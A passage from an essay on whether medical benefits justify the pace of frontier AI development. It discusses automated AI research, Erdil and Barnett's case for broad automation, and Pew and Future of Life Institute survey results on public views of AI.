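The calculation is useful for showing what defenders of the present pace have to believe. On these figures, a very small gain in safety would outweigh the millions of deaths from disease, so they need to argue that the risk is tiny, that a delay would not reduce it, or that the benefits are far greater than six million lives a year. Each of these claims is arguable, but faster science supports only the last.

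The order in which companies automate research also makes the pace of AI development harder to defend. Dean's company will start with machine learning, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also says it does not know how to safely achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Starting with AI research makes commercial sense because software experiments are fast and the engineers understand them. But work on making AI more capable may then speed up before any other science, which would leave less time to make AI safe, and this could happen before AI has cured anyone. OpenAI replies that automated research will also help with safety, and that people still set priorities and decide what to release.

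### Broad automation and the economic value of research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that formal research has produced only a modest share of past economic growth. They attribute much of the rest to investment in buildings and machines, and to firms learning by doing. They conclude that AI that could do ordinary work across the economy would add far more value than AI that only did research.

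They also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. A scientist's job includes handling equipment, supervising people, and dealing with undocumented problems. An AI system that could do all of that could do most other jobs too, and companies would probably automate many of the easier ones first. On this view, automated laboratories are unlikely to cure disease while other work stays the same.

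Erdil and Barnett later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work in general, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But it is still a useful correction to how AI companies talk. If most of the money is in broad automation, investors will fund general agents whether or not they help science, and companies have a commercial reason to build them, which they mention less often than curing cancer. Anthropic hopes that biology will run on Claude as coding does, which suggests that it sees the life sciences partly as its next large market.

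The promise of cures may still be sincere. Economic value is also a poor guide to what matters most, since a cheap cure for malaria would save many people without adding much to world output. But people who support frontier AI for the sake of medicine should consider that medicine may be a small part of what the systems end up doing. The same systems would also do office work, and people would lose those jobs, so an account of the benefits and costs should include these effects along with the cures.

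A protein predictor can't do an accountant's job. So if AI companies are really competing to automate work broadly, narrow tools like AlphaFold wouldn't satisfy them, however well those tools served patients.

### What the public supports

Surveys suggest that people like scientific uses of AI much more than they like AI in general. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked roughly 5,000 American adults what AI should be used for. About three-quarters thought it should play at least a small part in forecasting the weather, and two-thirds said the same about developing new medicines. Only about a quarter wanted it to advise people on their faith in God. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

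A company that wants public approval therefore has good reason to talk about medicine and weather, and DeepMind has acclaimed systems for both. This fits the idea that science improves the reputation of general AI but doesn't prove it. Americans were still more worried than hopeful about AI in 2025, years after AlphaFold became famous, so any improvement was either small or limited to people who follow such work.

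In the same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, asked 2,000 American adults about the pace of AI development. Some 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute's views may have influenced the wording, and many respondents had probably thought little about the subject, but the gap is so wide that a fairer question would be unlikely to reverse it.

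The two surveys are compatible, because a person can want AI to help find new medicines without wanting companies to build superhuman AI as fast as they can. Neither survey included a choice between new medicines and slower AI development. A better question would be whether people prefer a programme that produces some cures with narrow tools or one that might produce more cures sooner with general agents, but with a greater risk of disaster. Until someone asks that question, AI companies can't fairly cite public enthusiasm for new medicines as support for how fast they are building frontier models.
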